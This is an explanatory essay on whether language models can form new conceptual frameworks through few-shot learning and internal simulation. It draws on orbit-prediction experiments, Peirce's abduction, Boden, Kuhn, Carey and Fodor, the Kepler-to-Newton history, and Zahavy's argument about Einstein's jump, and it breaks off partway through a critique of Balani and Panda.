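# Whether few-shot learning and internal simulation can enable AI systems to form new conceptual frameworks

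## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of human writing to predict text one small piece at a time. Researchers disagree about whether such a program could form a new conceptual framework, a set of basic concepts and assumptions that determines which questions people can ask and which answers they can state. Sceptics hold that it can only recombine the concepts in its training data. Others think it might go beyond those concepts by working out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples and by running a rough simulation of a situation that no text describes.

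The usual example comes from planetary astronomy. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This geometry predicted very precisely where a planet would be, but it didn't explain why planets move that way, and it applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later introduced a force of gravity. Kepler's ellipses follow from it, and it also applies to falling stones and tides.

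Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reproduced this contrast with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained it on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions well, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. The forces were wrong, and the law of gravity they implied was nonsensical and changed depending on which part of the data was used. Vafa remarked in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that Kepler's and Newton's models did about equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas also carried over to new tasks. The experiment shows that a model can predict orbits very well without a usable concept of force, though it used a small special-purpose network and does not settle what the largest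 language models can do.

The contrast slightly understates Kepler's achievement. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an imaginary inventor of Kepler's day who builds a mechanical neural network and uses it to fit smooth curves to the recorded positions, one for longitude and one for latitude. That machine would also make predictions, but it would contain no orbit. Kepler's ellipse is already a new idea by comparison, because it explains points on the sky as consequences of a body moving through space. There are at least two steps, from curve to orbit and from orbit to force, and anyone who claims that a machine has "gone beyond prediction" should say which kind of step they mean.

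### What training rewards

Next-token prediction is training a model to assign high probability to the next piece of text given the text before it. The pieces, or tokens, are words and fragments of words. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and p_θ for the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss therefore rewards giving high probability to whatever the human author wrote, and it punishes confident misses hardest. It has no term for truth or originality. A physics textbook from 1890 that takes the ether for granted rewards the model for predicting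 the ether.

It also has no term for how the model arrives at its probabilities, and many arguments overlook this. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a "Redescription Fallacy", which is to infer that a model cannot have some capacity because it only predicts the next token. A piano is only a set of hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. The inference also needs an argument that no next-token predictor could implement the capacity in question. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, add that models of this type are non-identifiable, meaning that the statistical fit does not single out one model. Good statistical generalisation therefore cannot by itself explain what a given model does. A low loss does not prove understanding either, as the orbit experiment showed.

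"Next-token predictor" also describes only part of how developers now make these systems. After training a model to predict the next token, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole answer, a person or program scores it, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. In the version Millière and Buckner describe, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its scores guide the training. Developers have since added many problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and coding. Models trained on these problems reason at length before they answer, trying an approach and dropping it when it fails.

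This matters to the dispute because reinforcement learning scores the finished answer, so a line of reasoning that no human author would have written can score well if its answer is correct. But someone must still supply the scorer, and nobody has an answer key for a theory that does not yet exist. Reinforcement learning weakens the sceptic's argument from the loss but, as far as I can see from the structure of the training alone, does not refute it.

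### A new rule from a few examples

Few-shot learning, also called in-context learning, is doing a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) illustrates it with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which the model completes with 12. Each sum in the examples is one too high, so the model has to pick up the rule a + b + 1 and apply it to 8 and 3.

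They count this as evidence against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which merely output the most likely next word. Taken alone, "8 + 3 =" is almost certainly most likely to be followed by 11. But the model is trained to predict each token from all the text before it, and after two sums that are each one too high, 12 may well be the most likely token. If so, the model is doing just what its training rewards. The example does count against the cruder view that the model looks up how often 11 has followed 8 + 3. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues do not claim much more themselves. They say the examples direct the model to the relevant part of what it learned in training, and it extrapolates from there.

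Two examples are also too few to determine the rule. The formula 4a − b + 4 fits both of them exactly, and for 8 and 3 it gives 33. Hardly anyone would answer 33, because people and models favour some rules over others before they see any data. Machine-learning researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. A small change to addition is an easy guess for a model whose training text is full of addition, and this rule only combines things the model already has, a sum and the number one. Few-shot learning can plainly find new rules of this sort, but it is much less clear whether it can find a rule whose components are missing from the training data. That harder question is the one that matters for conceptual frameworks.

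### Simulation, and why "approximate" matters

Internal simulation is computing, step by step and approximately, how a situation would unfold, without observing it. Someone who turns a sofa round in her head to see whether it will clear the landing is doing this. The internal representation on which the simulation runs, covering both the states of the situation and the way one state leads to the next, is a world model. Quanta Magazine compares it to a "computational snow globe". The idea is older than the technology: Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, trace it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. In symbols, a world model supplies a function f such that

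$$s_{t+1} \approx f(s_t, a_t)$$

where s is the state at a given moment and a is whatever action someone takes.

Li and colleagues require less. They ask only that a network represent the current state of the world in a form that a simple function can read off, and they deliberately leave the simulation of changes to later work. They do exclude lookup tables, which a test of accuracy would let through. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, but it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game, since the table is useless for any sequence not stored in it.

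Vafa and colleagues define the term through behaviour instead. A world model assigns each input x to a state φ(x), and data are consistent with it when the output depends only on the state, y = g(φ(x)). If two orders of moves lead to the same board, a system that has learned the board should treat them alike when it takes up a new task. Tests of a system's internal activity and tests of its behaviour can give different results. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 follow-up on planetary motion, found that a transformer given only the last two positions came to encode Newtonian force, which a simple readout could recover from its internal activity. A transformer with a longer context fitted ellipses. Even the first network never output Newton's equations, and it had no way of stating the quantity it encoded, which a physicist would recognise as force.

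Every simulation is "approximate", and none needs to be exact. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires only that a world model represent what is needed for useful prediction and control. When Vafa and colleagues generated their solar systems, they left out the planets' pull on one another because it is tiny beside the Sun's. Requiring exactness would rule out every thought experiment in physics. But what a simulation omits limits what anyone can discover with it. Astronomers discovered Neptune through its pull on Uranus, and nobody could have discovered it in a simulation that left out such pulls. Small errors also build up over many steps. A simulation therefore needs to keep the features on which the new idea depends, and it is hard to know whether it does before someone has had the idea.

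### Deduction, induction and abduction

Much of the dispute uses terms from the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, who sorted inferences by how they combine a rule, a case and a result. Suppose a bakery closes on Mondays. A regular customer who knows this, and knows that today is Monday, concludes that the door will be locked. This is deduction, which infers a result from a rule and a case, and its conclusion must be true if the premises are. A newcomer who finds the door locked several Mondays in a row concludes that the bakery closes on Mondays. This is induction, which infers a rule from cases and results. Then one Thursday the regular customer finds the door locked. She knows that the bakery closes when the baker is ill, so she supposes that he is ill today. This is abduction, which infers a hypothesis that would explain a surprising result, and the hypothesis may be wrong.

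Peirce used "abduction" for the reasoning by which we set up a hypothesis, and he stressed the role of surprise in it. When an expectation fails, he wrote in his *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), we feel "the need of a new idea" to connect the surprising fact with earlier experience. Philosophers now often use the word for choosing the best explanation among several, though Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, notes that Peirce's writings on abduction make no reference to a best explanation. The difference matters for testing because a model that picks the best of five hypotheses written by the experimenter has performed abduction only in the modern sense.

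Abduction does not guarantee a new framework either. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, and they supposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on it. This was a good abduction, but it kept Newton's concepts. General relativity later explained the shift by replacing them. Einstein spoke of a "jump" from experience to new axioms that logic alone does not supply, and Zahavy (2026) says in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are structurally unable to make it. The jump may not be a single ability. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes four routes by which mathematicians reach new ideas and leaves open whether all of them are abduction in Peirce's sense. If the jump involves several abilities, a model could fail one test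 of it and pass another.

### How the question arose, and how to take it up

The background to this question is an older debate about what language models learn from text, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that text is a projection of the world and that a network trained to predict text learns a compressed representation of that world. Critics attribute the models' success to "approximate retrieval" from an enormous memory.

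In 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, applied the debate to scientific discovery in *The Einstein AI model*, a response to the prediction that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf had been a straight-A student who could guess exam questions in advance, but as a doctoral student he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent ideas that weren't already in a book. He argued that people often wrongly picture Newton or Einstein as a scaled-up good student, and that Copernicus had to go against everything his training had taught him. In his view, current models do "manifold filling", or filling the gaps between things people already know, and the hard benchmarks of the time reward this because they consist of closed questions with known answers. He wanted tests of whether a model can challenge its own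 training data, take bold counterfactual approaches, make general proposals from tiny hints and ask non-obvious questions that open new research. Fortune (2025) later reported his comparison with the board game Go, in which he considered inventing the game a bigger achievement than playing it brilliantly.

The essay is an argument from analogy, but the fact that Wolf's skill at exams did not carry over to research does not show that the same must be true of a machine. His examples are also mixed, since special relativity changed what "simultaneous" means, whereas gene editing put a known bacterial mechanism to a new use. But he did recognize that a fair test might be to give a model a discovery it cannot know about and see whether it generates the right questions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has since proposed a version with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and general relativity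 as the target, according to The News' *New AGI benchmark*. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for such tests.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) observes that the debate still lacks a shared definition of the jump to a new framework and a measure that could decide between the competing claims. An assessor should therefore write down what would count as a new framework before looking at any output, because almost any fluent proposal can look original afterwards. The next step is to identify which ability is supposed to produce the framework. The claims about few-shot learning and simulation are separate, and either can fail alone, so it is best to test them in small artificial settings where the experimenter knows the true rule or the true state. If a model does well there, it is worth checking whether it will give up a familiar answer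 when the task excludes it, and then whether it can repeat a historical discovery from earlier texts alone, with great care that no later knowledge has leaked in.

An assessor should consider claimed discoveries last, though they attract the most attention. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) explains why they are difficult to use as evidence. Outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether a finding is new, and developers keep updating the models, so nobody can repeat the work. Researchers often leave out the transcripts that would show which ideas came from a person, and they seldom publish failed attempts. An assessor who starts with a claimed discovery has to deal with all these problems at once, before settling what the discovery was supposed to prove.

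## Deciding what counts as a new conceptual framework

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, calls an idea "P-creative" (P for psychological) if it is new to the mind that produced it, and "H-creative" (H for historical) if nobody had it before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is P-creative but not H-creative, because the proof has been known for some two thousand years. Boden thinks P-creativity is what needs explaining, because an H-creative idea is a P-creative idea that came first. People assessing AI systems can take the same view, and credit a program with doing what Newton did if it arrives at gravitation without having met it in its training data, even though physicists would learn nothing new.

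Boden also sorts creativity by how the idea comes about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means working out what the rules of an accepted style of thinking allow. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of those rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. Her example is Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, which broke the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms and opened up aromatic chemistry.

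Boden accepts that her scheme has no clear line between exploring and transforming, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the change was superficial. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, apply her three kinds to methods for getting research ideas out of language models. They conclude that current methods mostly stay at the combinational or exploratory level, with transformational creativity "still elusive". They assign each method a level according to how it works, and they call these assignments tendencies. This may help someone choose a method, but it doesn't help much in grading an idea a model has already produced.

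### Changes of paradigm and changes of concept

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of large conceptual changes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his account, scientists usually solve puzzles within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, standards and model solutions. As results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, scientists lose confidence in it, and eventually a rival replaces it. Old words then change their meaning, as when "planet" came to include the Earth and exclude the Sun and the Moon after Copernicus. Kuhn called the old and new paradigms incommensurable, meaning roughly that no neutral vocabulary fully translates one into the other.

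Kuhn's account of paradigm change suits history better than testing. A paradigm change happens to a whole community, often over decades, and someone assessing a model's output cannot wait that long. Kuhn also used the word "paradigm" loosely, and the philosopher Margaret Masterman counted 21 senses of it in his book. But an assessor can still ask what researchers in a field would have to give up if they accepted the idea, and which of their questions would stop making sense.

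The psychologist Susan Carey studies such changes on a smaller scale, in children as well as scientists. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) describes two kinds. In one, the new system can express things that the old one could not. A child who knows only whole numbers can say that the next number after 3 is 4, but once she counts fractions as numbers, 3 has no next number, because there is always another number between 3 and any larger one.

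In the other kind, the two systems divide up the same things differently. Young children have a single notion of heaviness that combines weight and density, and many are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. An adult cannot translate this notion as "weight" or as "density" without making the child's beliefs nonsensical. Carey calls this local incommensurability, because much else in the child's thinking stays the same.

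Her evidence is that children who succeed at one task that needs the new concept tend to succeed at the others. The change is slow because children first interpret what they hear using their old concepts. An assessor can test an AI model the same way. A single good answer shows little, but if the model has a new concept, its answers to many differently worded problems should change together.

### Fodor's objection

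The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody learns new concepts at all. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor’s Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, record how he put the argument at a symposium. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about it and confirm the hypothesis.
2. Anyone who can think about being C already has the concept C.
3. To form the hypothesis that a concept expresses the property of being C, the learner must think about being C.
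4. Therefore, nobody can learn a concept they do not already have.

To learn that a bachelor is an unmarried man, for instance, someone must already be able to think about unmarried men, which means she already has the concept. An earlier version of Fodor's argument covered only primitive concepts, those not composed of other concepts, and added the disputed premise that most concepts are primitive. The later version doesn't need that premise. Fodor allowed that people might acquire concepts without learning them, for example when an experience triggers them. His argument implies that Newton cannot have learned the concept of mass by testing the hypothesis that bodies attract in proportion to their mass, because he needed the concept to state the hypothesis.

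Carey replies that a learner can use a symbol before fully grasping what it will come to mean. In what she calls bootstrapping, the learner starts with placeholders, which are symbols that get most of their meaning from their relations to one another. Children can recite the counting words shortly after their second birthday, but at first "one, two, three, four" means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They need another one and a half to two years to work out how counting represents number. They learn the meanings of the first few words one at a time, then notice that each next word stands for one more thing, and extend this pattern to the rest of the list. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, accept that people learn new primitive concepts this way, but add that there are other ways to learn them and that bootstrapping is not a single process.

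The philosopher Georges Rey objects that children who can make this step must have been able to express numbers all along. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, largely agree about what can be expressed in principle. A Turing-universal system can carry out every possible computation, so if the mind is such a system and concepts are computations, learning cannot add to what it can express. They note that a neural network's possible weights are likewise there from the start, and training only selects among them.

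They then make two points against Fodor. First, concepts may be built from parts that are not concepts, just as a text file consists of bits and not of smaller files. Second, real minds have limited capacity. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols, so it cannot have a thought that needs six. If it names two groups of three symbols, it can then have that thought using only the two names.

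The second point holds only if "new" means out of reach in practice. Fodor considered practical limits theoretically uninteresting, so the point probably would not have persuaded him. But an assessor can accept this weaker sense, because in the stronger sense Newton learned nothing new either. A sceptic who uses Fodor's argument against language models has to apply it to physicists as well.

### Four grades of novelty

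A more useful baseline than everything a mind could ever express is the vocabulary and assumptions of a field at a given date. Measured against that baseline, a new idea can do any of the following:

1. Recombine known concepts. The idea joins concepts or results that the field already has.
2. Find a new rule in a given vocabulary. The idea states an unknown regularity in terms that everyone in the field already uses.
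3. Introduce a new basic concept. The idea needs a term that the old vocabulary cannot define, and people learn it through its links with other terms and with observations.
4. Replace the assumptions of a field. The idea contradicts something that the field took for granted, so that some old questions lose their point and new ones arise.

Only a new basic concept or a replaced assumption changes the framework. Abbreviating mass times velocity as "momentum" counts as recombination, even though Rule and Piantadosi's five-symbol mind might gain a great deal from it. A low grade is not a criticism, since Boden points out that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. A single episode can contain several grades, as the progress from Kepler to Newton does.

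### From Kepler's ellipses to Newton's gravitation

Kepler spent years on the orbit of Mars, using the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. Astronomers since antiquity had built the motions of the planets out of circles, and so had Copernicus. One of Kepler's circular models was wrong by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. He rejected it because he trusted Brahe's measurements to be better than that. He published the ellipse in 1609, and in 1619 he added what is now his third law:

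$$\frac{a^3}{T^2} = K$$

Here a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, T is the planet's period (the time it takes to orbit the Sun), and K is the same for every planet. If a is in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and T is in years, K is 1. For Jupiter, a is 5.20 and T is 11.86, so a³ and T² are both about 141. This is a clear case of a new rule in an existing vocabulary, because every astronomer already used distances and periods.

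Kepler also wanted a cause for the planets' motion, and proposed that the Sun gives off a *vis motrix*, or moving force, that drives them round. Carey treats this term as a placeholder that Kepler filled in using analogies with light and magnetism. The *vis motrix* was a precursor of Newton's gravity, but Kepler thought that a planet would come to rest if nothing pushed it, so his force had to keep it moving. In Newton's physics, a planet with no force on it would carry on in a straight line forever, and the Sun's gravity bends its path.

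The inverse-square law took only recombination. In 1673 Christiaan Huygens published his results on circular motion, from which it follows, in modern terms, that a body moving at speed v in a circle of radius r accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. For a planet on a circular orbit v is 2πr/T, and Kepler's third law gives T² = r³/K, so

$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2} = \frac{4\pi^2 K}{r^2}$$

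The acceleration towards the Sun therefore falls off with the square of the distance. Edmond Halley had reached this conclusion by 1684, when he visited Newton and asked what orbit such an attraction would produce. Newton replied that it would be an ellipse. His work on the proof grew into the *Principia* (1687).

The *Principia* also introduced a new basic concept, mass. People had usually measured the amount of matter in a thing by its weight. But in 1672 the astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock from Paris ran slow in Cayenne, near the equator, which suggested that weight depends on place. Newton distinguished mass, which stays the same, from weight, which is the pull on that mass at a given place. He defined mass through density and volume, and the physicist Ernst Mach later complained that this is circular, since density is itself mass per unit of volume. Such a circle is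 just what Carey would predict, because on her account people acquire sets of interdefined concepts together. Newton's theory also corrects Kepler's third law. In modern notation it gives

$$\frac{a^3}{T^2} = \frac{G(M+m)}{4\pi^2}$$

where M is the Sun's mass, m is the planet's and G is a constant. K is therefore not quite the same for every planet. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so its K is about a tenth of a per cent larger than that of a very light planet. Kepler could have noticed such a difference with good enough instruments, but he could not have written this formula, because his vocabulary had no m.

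Newton also replaced assumptions of the field. He applied one set of laws to the heavens and the Earth, and he treated bodies as attracting each other across empty space, although many of his contemporaries thought that matter could act only by contact. Huygens and Leibniz objected, and Newton himself offered no mechanism. Kuhn describes how later physicists, who could not do without the *Principia*, gradually came to accept attraction as a basic property of matter. The whole change took many people more than a century, so an assessor who expects a model to make it in a single answer is asking for more than any one physicist achieved.

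### Four questions to ask of any claim

A grade describes an idea, but it doesn't show how much of the idea came from the system. Four questions help to establish that.

Whether a concept counts as new depends on the baseline. An orbit is a new concept relative to a table of positions in the sky, but Copernicus already had orbits, and Kepler changed their shape and the way a planet's speed varies along them. For a language model, the baseline has to include its training data and its prompt, which may contain ideas that no textbook mentions.

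One criterion is who posed the problem. Halley brought Newton a well-formed question. Similarly, people supplied the question before BACON, a family of programs begun in the 1970s, rediscovered Kepler's third law. Boden counts this as exploration. She thinks Galileo and others took the great step when they asked whether mathematics could describe observable events at all.

*Who supplied the constraints and the form of the answer?* BACON's programmers told it to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first, so it checked for a constant or a straight line before trying a ratio or a product. They also cleaned up the data for the first version, though later versions worked on the original noisy data. With two variables and those instructions, it does not take a long search to find a³/T², the constant in Kepler's third law. Kepler had to choose his own variables, and he had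 earlier tried to explain the planets' distances by nesting the five regular solids inside one another.

*Does the new concept help solve other problems?* The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so by the inverse-square law the Earth's pull on it should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker than at the surface. A stone falls about 4.9 metres in its first second. The Moon should therefore fall the same distance below a straight path in one minute, and it does. Newton also applied the concept to tides and comets, whereas the *vis motrix* had little use outside the solar system. The orbit-predicting network of Vafa and colleagues fails this test because its implied law of gravity kept changing. Boden describes a comparable weakness in a graphics program by Karl Sims, which produced images radically unlike their predecessors but could not sustain a style because the next mutation might obscure whatever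 had just appeared.

### One case, two grades

Suppose researchers give a program the astronomy of 1600 together with Brahe's observations, and it returns an elliptical orbit with the Sun at one focus. One assessor calls this a new rule in an existing vocabulary, because Greek geometers had studied the ellipse some eighteen centuries before Kepler and astronomers already knew what planets and orbits were. Another says the program has replaced an assumption of the field, because astronomers had taken circles for granted. The assessors agree on every fact about the output, but the first judges it by the words it uses and the second by the beliefs it contradicts.

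The question about constraints may settle the matter. If the researchers asked the program to fit an ellipse, they had already dropped the circle themselves, and the program found at most a rule. If they asked only why Mars strays from its predicted place, and the program tried circles and rejected them, the second assessor has a better case. He would still have to show that the program worked out what follows from rejecting circles. If it went on to calculate which combination of circles carries Venus, it would have a better curve for Mars but would still be relying on the old assumption.

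It seems safest to record the lower grade until the system uses the idea on a problem that nobody had in mind when setting the task. In the standard they write beforehand, the assessors should also state which grade would count as success.

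## The argument that next-token prediction cannot produce one

In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew a diagram of how physicists arrive at theories. A line at the bottom stands for sense experience. A curve rises from it to a system of axioms, and from the axioms deductions lead down to particular statements, which the physicist checks against experience. The curve is the jump. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, built his case against language models on this diagram. He published it in January 2026, and it became a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year. Set out in steps, his argument is:

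1. To invent a theory such as general relativity, someone has to formulate its axioms.
2. Induction could not have supplied those axioms, because hardly any data called for them.
3. Deduction could not have supplied them, because every deduction starts from axioms.
4. So a third kind of inference, abduction, must have supplied them.
5. Language models have mastered induction and are mastering deduction, but they have no mechanism for abduction.
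6. Therefore language models cannot invent such a theory.

Only the claim that models lack abduction concerns machines. Everything before it is a reading of how Einstein found general relativity.

### Induction and the missing error

Newton's theory uses mass in two roles. A body's inertial mass m_i determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass m_g determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body

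$$m_i a = m_g g, \quad \text{so} \quad a = \frac{m_g}{m_i}\, g$$

All bodies therefore fall alike only if their gravitational and inertial masses are always in the same proportion. Newton's pendulum experiments showed that this holds to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later improved the precision to one part in a billion. Newton's theory did not explain why the proportion is constant, but its predictions were very accurate. The only known anomaly was that Mercury's elliptical orbit turned about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicted, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan.

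Zahavy concludes that a learner that improves by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce, so nothing would have pushed it towards a new theory of space and time. The most famous confirmation of general relativity, the bending of starlight by the Sun, came in 1919, four years after Einstein finished the theory.

Einstein developed general relativity to resolve a conflict between two theories. In special relativity (1905), whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the observer's motion, but Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person in free fall does not feel her own weight. This led him to the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. The principle also explains why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. In 1912 he turned to the geometry of curved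 spaces with the help of the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. They published a flawed draft in 1913, and Einstein completed the field equations in November 1915.

The history supports Zahavy on the scarcity of data, but he goes too far when he says there was no error signal. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) counts Mercury's anomaly among Einstein's starting points, and in December 1907 Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain it with a relativistic theory of gravity. Rival theories also predicted different values for the anomaly. The 1913 draft gave about 18 arcseconds a century, and a theory by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström made the ellipse turn backwards by about 7. The theory of November 1915 gave 43, in agreement with observation. Physicists could therefore use the anomaly to compare theories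 that had already been written down, though nobody got the idea of curved spacetime from it.

A small discrepancy can still produce a large loss. Suppose a model predicts Mercury's extra turning with a bell curve centred on Newton's value of zero and a standard deviation of one arcsecond. Ignoring a constant, the observed 43 arcseconds then gives a logarithmic loss of 43²/2, or about 925. But the model can cut this to about 4 just by widening the bell curve to a standard deviation of 43 arcseconds, which means predicting Newton's figure with less certainty. The large loss gives the model something to learn from, but the easiest way to reduce it does not lead to a new theory of gravity.

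### Discovery as compression

Zahavy's main opponent here is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2008 described scientific discovery as a kind of data compression. In his view a scientist looks for a short program that reproduces the observations, and the joy of discovery is the rate at which the observations become simpler to her. A standard way to make this precise is to minimise

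$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of the data when the hypothesis helps to encode them. A better theory makes the total shorter. Zahavy grants that programs in this spirit have recovered differential equations and conservation laws where data were plentiful.

A defender of Schmidhuber can say that Einstein, who had little data to compress, compressed theories instead by replacing separate accounts of inertia and gravity with one. Zahavy answers that the simplicity of general relativity is visible only in hindsight. Einstein tried tensors he later abandoned and equations that were wrong, and curved geometry lengthened the description of physics before shortening it. A program designed to compress might instead have kept Newton's theory and added Vulcan, a hypothetical planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

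Astronomers did try simple repairs of this sort. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity falls off with the distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which accounts for Mercury's orbit by adjusting one constant. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's orbit later ruled this out. A program that compressed all of astronomy at once would also have had to drop Hall's repair, so Zahavy's answer works best against a greedy compressor, one that accepts a change only if it shortens the description immediately. A program that plans for total compression over a long search could accept a longer description for a while, but the number of longer descriptions to try would make the search difficult.

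The equality of inertial and gravitational mass raises a more awkward problem for the compression view. Before Einstein, a physicist could already write down one mass for each body and add a rule that the two kinds are equal. Einstein's principle removes the need for that rule, which saves one line in a description of all of physics. If we measure a discovery's importance by the bits it saves, this part of general relativity was very minor.

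### Deduction and what Zahavy concedes

Zahavy concedes that current models can do a lot by deduction. He thinks a model could find the conflict between Maxwell's constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time, much as a program finds a bug in code. He also thinks it could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915, and then Mercury's orbit from the field equations. It might even have caught the mistake of 1913, when Grossmann had a curvature expression close to the right one but concluded that it did not reduce to Newton's law for weak, unchanging fields. The mistake came from what he and Einstein assumed about such fields, and a program could have tried dropping one assumption after another.

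Proposing a field theory of gravity by imitating Maxwell's equations is an analogy, though Zahavy calls it "fundamentally a deduction". Maxwell's equations entail nothing about gravity, and the proposal might have been wrong. Choosing which assumption to blame for a failed derivation is also a guess, close to abduction in Peirce's sense. If models can do these things, Zahavy has conceded that they can do a modest amount of abduction, while calling it deduction.

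Deduction needs axioms by definition, but what counts as an axiom depends on where one starts. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, report Zheng-Xin's objection to Zahavy, which cites Richard Feynman's later reconstruction of general relativity. Feynman began with special relativity and quantum field theory and treated gravity as the exchange of a massless particle with two units of spin. From there he reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, without assuming the equivalence principle at the start. Einstein's jump was therefore not the only way to reach the theory, but the example does not show that anyone could have avoided a jump in 1907, because quantum field theory did not yet exist and somebody still had to supply its premises.

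Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, but *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* applies the same three-way division of inference to mathematics. It finds that none of the three kinds accounts for new content by itself.

The remaining claim is that models have no mechanism for abduction. Zahavy bases it mainly on their lack of sensory experience, which he thinks Einstein relied on when he imagined a physicist in an accelerating elevator. But he also says that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, requires an abductive leap but leaves out the simulated experience. So he seems to think that a model may be able to explain an observation someone gives it but cannot imagine the observation for itself, which is a much narrower claim than that it lacks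 abduction altogether.

He adds, citing studies from 2024, that models which struggle to work out the rules of arithmetic can hardly be expected to invent new physics. That evidence is now outdated. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) mention that while they were writing the paper, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

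### Planck and the cost of error

Balani and Panda accept Zahavy's conclusion about current models but give a different reason for it. Their case is Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

$$E = h\nu$$

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a new constant. Classical physics implied that a hot body emits infinite energy at high frequencies. Deduction had produced this result and could not remove it, they argue, and the data did not call for energy units. Planck changed the axioms because the old ones had become too costly to keep.

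Balani and Panda's history is doubtful. Planck had been defending a formula by Wilhelm Wien, and in the autumn of 1900 new measurements at low frequencies contradicted it. He found a formula that fitted them and then looked for a derivation, which led him to the energy units. He did not start from the problem of infinite energy, which was named the "ultraviolet catastrophe" only in 1911. So an error signal led to a new rule before anyone had the new concept, much as Kepler's third law came before Newton's theory of gravitation. Balani and Panda themselves note that Planck's formula fitted the data without the deeper claim.

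They turn the idea of cost into a formal condition. A system can produce a new axiom only if

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{cost}}}{\partial \varepsilon} > 0, \qquad \varepsilon = |\hat{y} - y^*|$$

which means that the physical cost of its operations rises with the gap ε between its prediction ŷ and the truth y*. They then prove that the entropy of a transformer's next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, is a function only of the weights, the sampling temperature and the prompt. From this they infer that the entropy cannot depend on whether a prompt goes beyond the training data. The inference fails. A model could have high entropy on every unfamiliar prompt and low entropy on every familiar one, and the entropy would still be a function of the prompt.

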